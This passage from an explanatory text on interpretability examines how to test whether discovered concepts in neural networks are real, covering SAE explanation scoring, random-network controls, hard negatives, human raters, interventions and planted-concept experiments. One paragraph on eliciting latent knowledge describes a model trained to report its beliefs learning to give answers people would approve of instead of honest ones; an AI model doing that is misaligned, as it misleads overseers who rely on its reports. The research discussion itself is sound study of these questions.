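Descriptions also depend on which examples the language model sees. One feature for weakly stained tissue responded most strongly to empty slides, which are weakly stained in a sense. Someone who looked only at the top examples would describe the feature as "empty slide". For the tissue and satellite images, examples from a wider range of activations worked better than the most extreme ones.

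A description that is too broad can easily pass detection scoring. Suppose a feature responds to vaccines, and the description is "medical topics". The test uses 50 texts that activate the feature and 50 random ones, two of which are about other medical topics. The description gets 98 of the 100 right. If all 50 random texts were replaced with texts about other medical topics, it would get only 50 right.

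### Explanations of networks that learned nothing

A high detection score also doesn't show that the model learned the concept in training. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the activations of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on those of copies with random weights. They then had Llama 3.1 70B explain 100 features from each SAE. For the largest model, the fuzzing scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. A control in which a word got a new random vector every time it appeared scored close to chance.

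Even an untrained network gives each word its own vector, so an SAE, like a probe, can detect single words. In the untrained control, one feature responded to "trainers" and another to "papers". Such features are easy to explain, and the explanations are often correct.

Researchers at Anthropic had reached the opposite conclusion in 2023, when they found that explanation scores clearly separated a trained one-layer network from a random one. Heap and colleagues also found lower scores for random versions of their smallest models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. They did find another difference between trained and random networks, which the average explanation score doesn't show. SAE features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range of words, while those in random networks stayed tied to one word or a few.

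A related study, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), kept the language model intact and randomised part of the SAE. It reports that the partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for explanations, compared with 0.90 for normal ones. In a test that uses one feature to detect a known concept, the partly random SAEs scored 0.69 and the normal ones 0.72.

SAEs may still be better than chance despite these figures. The closest matches generally come from a version in which each feature's direction starts at random and can then move, as long as its cosine with the starting direction stays at 0.8 or above. Such a direction can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to its starting point, which leaves a lot of room for learning. With the directions completely fixed, one type of SAE explained 58% of the variance instead of 85%. When the encoder,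 which determines what activates a feature, was random instead, only about 30% of features had explanation scores above 0.7.

Detecting a known concept is the exception, since completely fixed directions and learned ones both scored 0.70 at one setting. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this partly to dictionary size. Among 73,728 features, a few will match almost any concept by chance, which is the multiple-testing problem again. They describe their results as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs in general.

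### Rival descriptions

Hard negatives, the near misses that helped CQG-MBQA reject broad questions, can also separate two descriptions that usually apply to the same inputs. In one case, the CCS experiments did not separate two such descriptions. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probe for Alice's opinion may not represent an opinion. In the prompts, "positive" or "negative" appeared once as Alice's view and again as the proposed answer, so the probe may only have detected whether the two words matched. Stating her view without either word, for example by writing that she loved the film, would help settle this.

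Good hard negatives, which resemble the positive examples in everything except the concept, are difficult to find among real images. Meissen and colleagues searched for such images and used them to write descriptions rather than to test them. The descriptions were worse than those written with random negatives. Synthetic image pairs helped slightly for faces, where a program can remove a pair of glasses, but not for satellite images, where removing open water means replacing most of the picture.

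A false concept passes this test if nobody thinks of the rival that would show that it is false. A language model can suggest rivals, but if it also wrote the original description, it is likely to miss the same ones again.

### Asking people

Human raters don't share all of a language model's blind spots. Rating tasks are most useful when the answer can be wrong. For example, annotators in He and colleagues' study had to choose which of two texts activated a feature. Asking whether a description sounds sensible is a much weaker test, because a vague or false description can also sound sensible.

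Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) identify a similar danger in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. A model trained to report its beliefs may learn to give answers that people would judge to be true instead of answering honestly. A generator of concept descriptions could fail in the same way if its reward came from human approval.

People can also reject a concept that is real. In one experiment by Wen and colleagues, five annotators guessed which of two blog posts a man had written. They were right 60% of the time, while the model trained on its own labels was right 80% of the time. Raters with 60% accuracy would be poor judges of whether a direction represents the author's gender. For familiar concepts, human rating is therefore a stronger test than an automatic score, but it may be a weaker one for concepts that only a model can detect.

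### Changing the direction

An *intervention* tests whether the model uses the concept, which none of these other tests shows. It changes the activations along the concept's direction and checks whether the output changes as the description predicts. A good test also checks that nothing else changes.

RAVEL, a benchmark for such edits, uses facts about places and other entities. For example, a language model reads "Paris", and the researcher replaces some of the SAE's feature strengths with those for "Tokyo". The edit succeeds if the model's output now puts Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. The score averages how often the intended change happens and how often the other facts stay the same.

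This test is harder to pass by accident than detection scoring, but Korznikov and colleagues' partly random SAEs scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for normal ones. SAEs with completely fixed directions or encoders scored lower, around 0.6. Scores may be this high partly because the test learns which features to replace. A combination of features can produce the right edit even if none of them individually represents a country, so a high score supports the combination but not the name of each feature.

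An intervention also can't correct a concept's wording. The health question and the medical-leaflet question from the eight-sentence example have identical answers, so they produce the same direction and the same intervention.

An output embedding may have no later layer to observe, but one can still check whether a concept affects comparisons. In the eight-sentence example, the sentence about dog bites (7, 6) is closest to the one about vaccines (6, 6), at a distance of 1, and the one about the horse (4, 6) is second, at a distance of 2. Removing the first number, which records health, reduces both distances to 0, so a search engine could no longer rank the dog-bite sentence above the horse sentence. In a real embedding, removing the concept should change comparisons more than removing a random direction does.

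### Planting the answer

The surest way to test whether a method finds real concepts is to run it on data built from known ones. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known directions, about 20 of which were active at a time. They then trained four types of SAE on these activations, giving each the correct number of features.

When all directions were equally common, one type, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them. The other three explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none, with one finding only 3 of 3,200. In a more realistic version, some directions were thousands of times more common than others. TopK then recovered 43%, and the other types 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. All four explained about 71% of the variance, so explained variance did not show which type had recovered the most directions.

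The results depend heavily on how the concepts are planted. Heap and colleagues planted 512 directions in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, and SAEs recovered them almost perfectly when the sparsity penalty was right. Nobody knows whether this set-up or Korznikov and colleagues' is closer to a real language model. Korznikov and colleagues' directions were also active independently of one another, whereas real concepts such as hospitals and doctors often appear together.

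Because the planted concept is known, a false concept can't pass this test. But the test evaluates the method rather than any particular discovery, so a method that finds every planted concept can still misname one it finds in a real model, especially if real concepts are rarer or more entangled than the planted ones.

### Three meanings of "real"

These tests check for different things. A concept can be real in the sense that a probe can decode it from the representation, that the model uses it, or that it helps a person do something. The feature for "papers" in an untrained network is real only in the first sense. The wrong answers in GSM8K's answer key are a useful discovery for anyone who relies on the benchmark, whether or not an embedding encodes them.

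The four views about where candidates should come from tend to favour different meanings:

| Source of candidates | Usual meaning of "real" | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | Readable from the representation | Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B to use its listed concepts |
| Prompted language model | Useful to a person | CQG-MBQA's questions must also separate clusters in an embedding |
| Generator trained by reward | Whatever the reward measures | – |
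| Geometry | Readable, and prominent enough for a calculation to find | HypotheSAEs keeps only features that predict a target |

Part of their disagreement is therefore about aims. The complaint that questions from a prompted model describe the data rather than the representation is serious for someone studying an embedding, but not for an engineer who wants to know what is new in this year's street scenes. Among trained generators, RLPO's reward measures influence on a classifier's output, while S²COPE's measures how well CLIP can match a phrase to a picture. There is no particular reason to expect a concept that scores well on one to score well on the other.

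Researchers with the same aim still disagree on factual questions, such as whether an SAE finds more than a search through stored examples and whether a verbalizer's text describes what the model used.

Whether CCS succeeded also depends on what "real" means. "Banana or Shed" is a correct discovery for someone who wants to know what the activations mainly record, and an intervention could show whether the model uses it. But the same result is a failure for Burns and colleagues, who wanted to find what the model represents as true.
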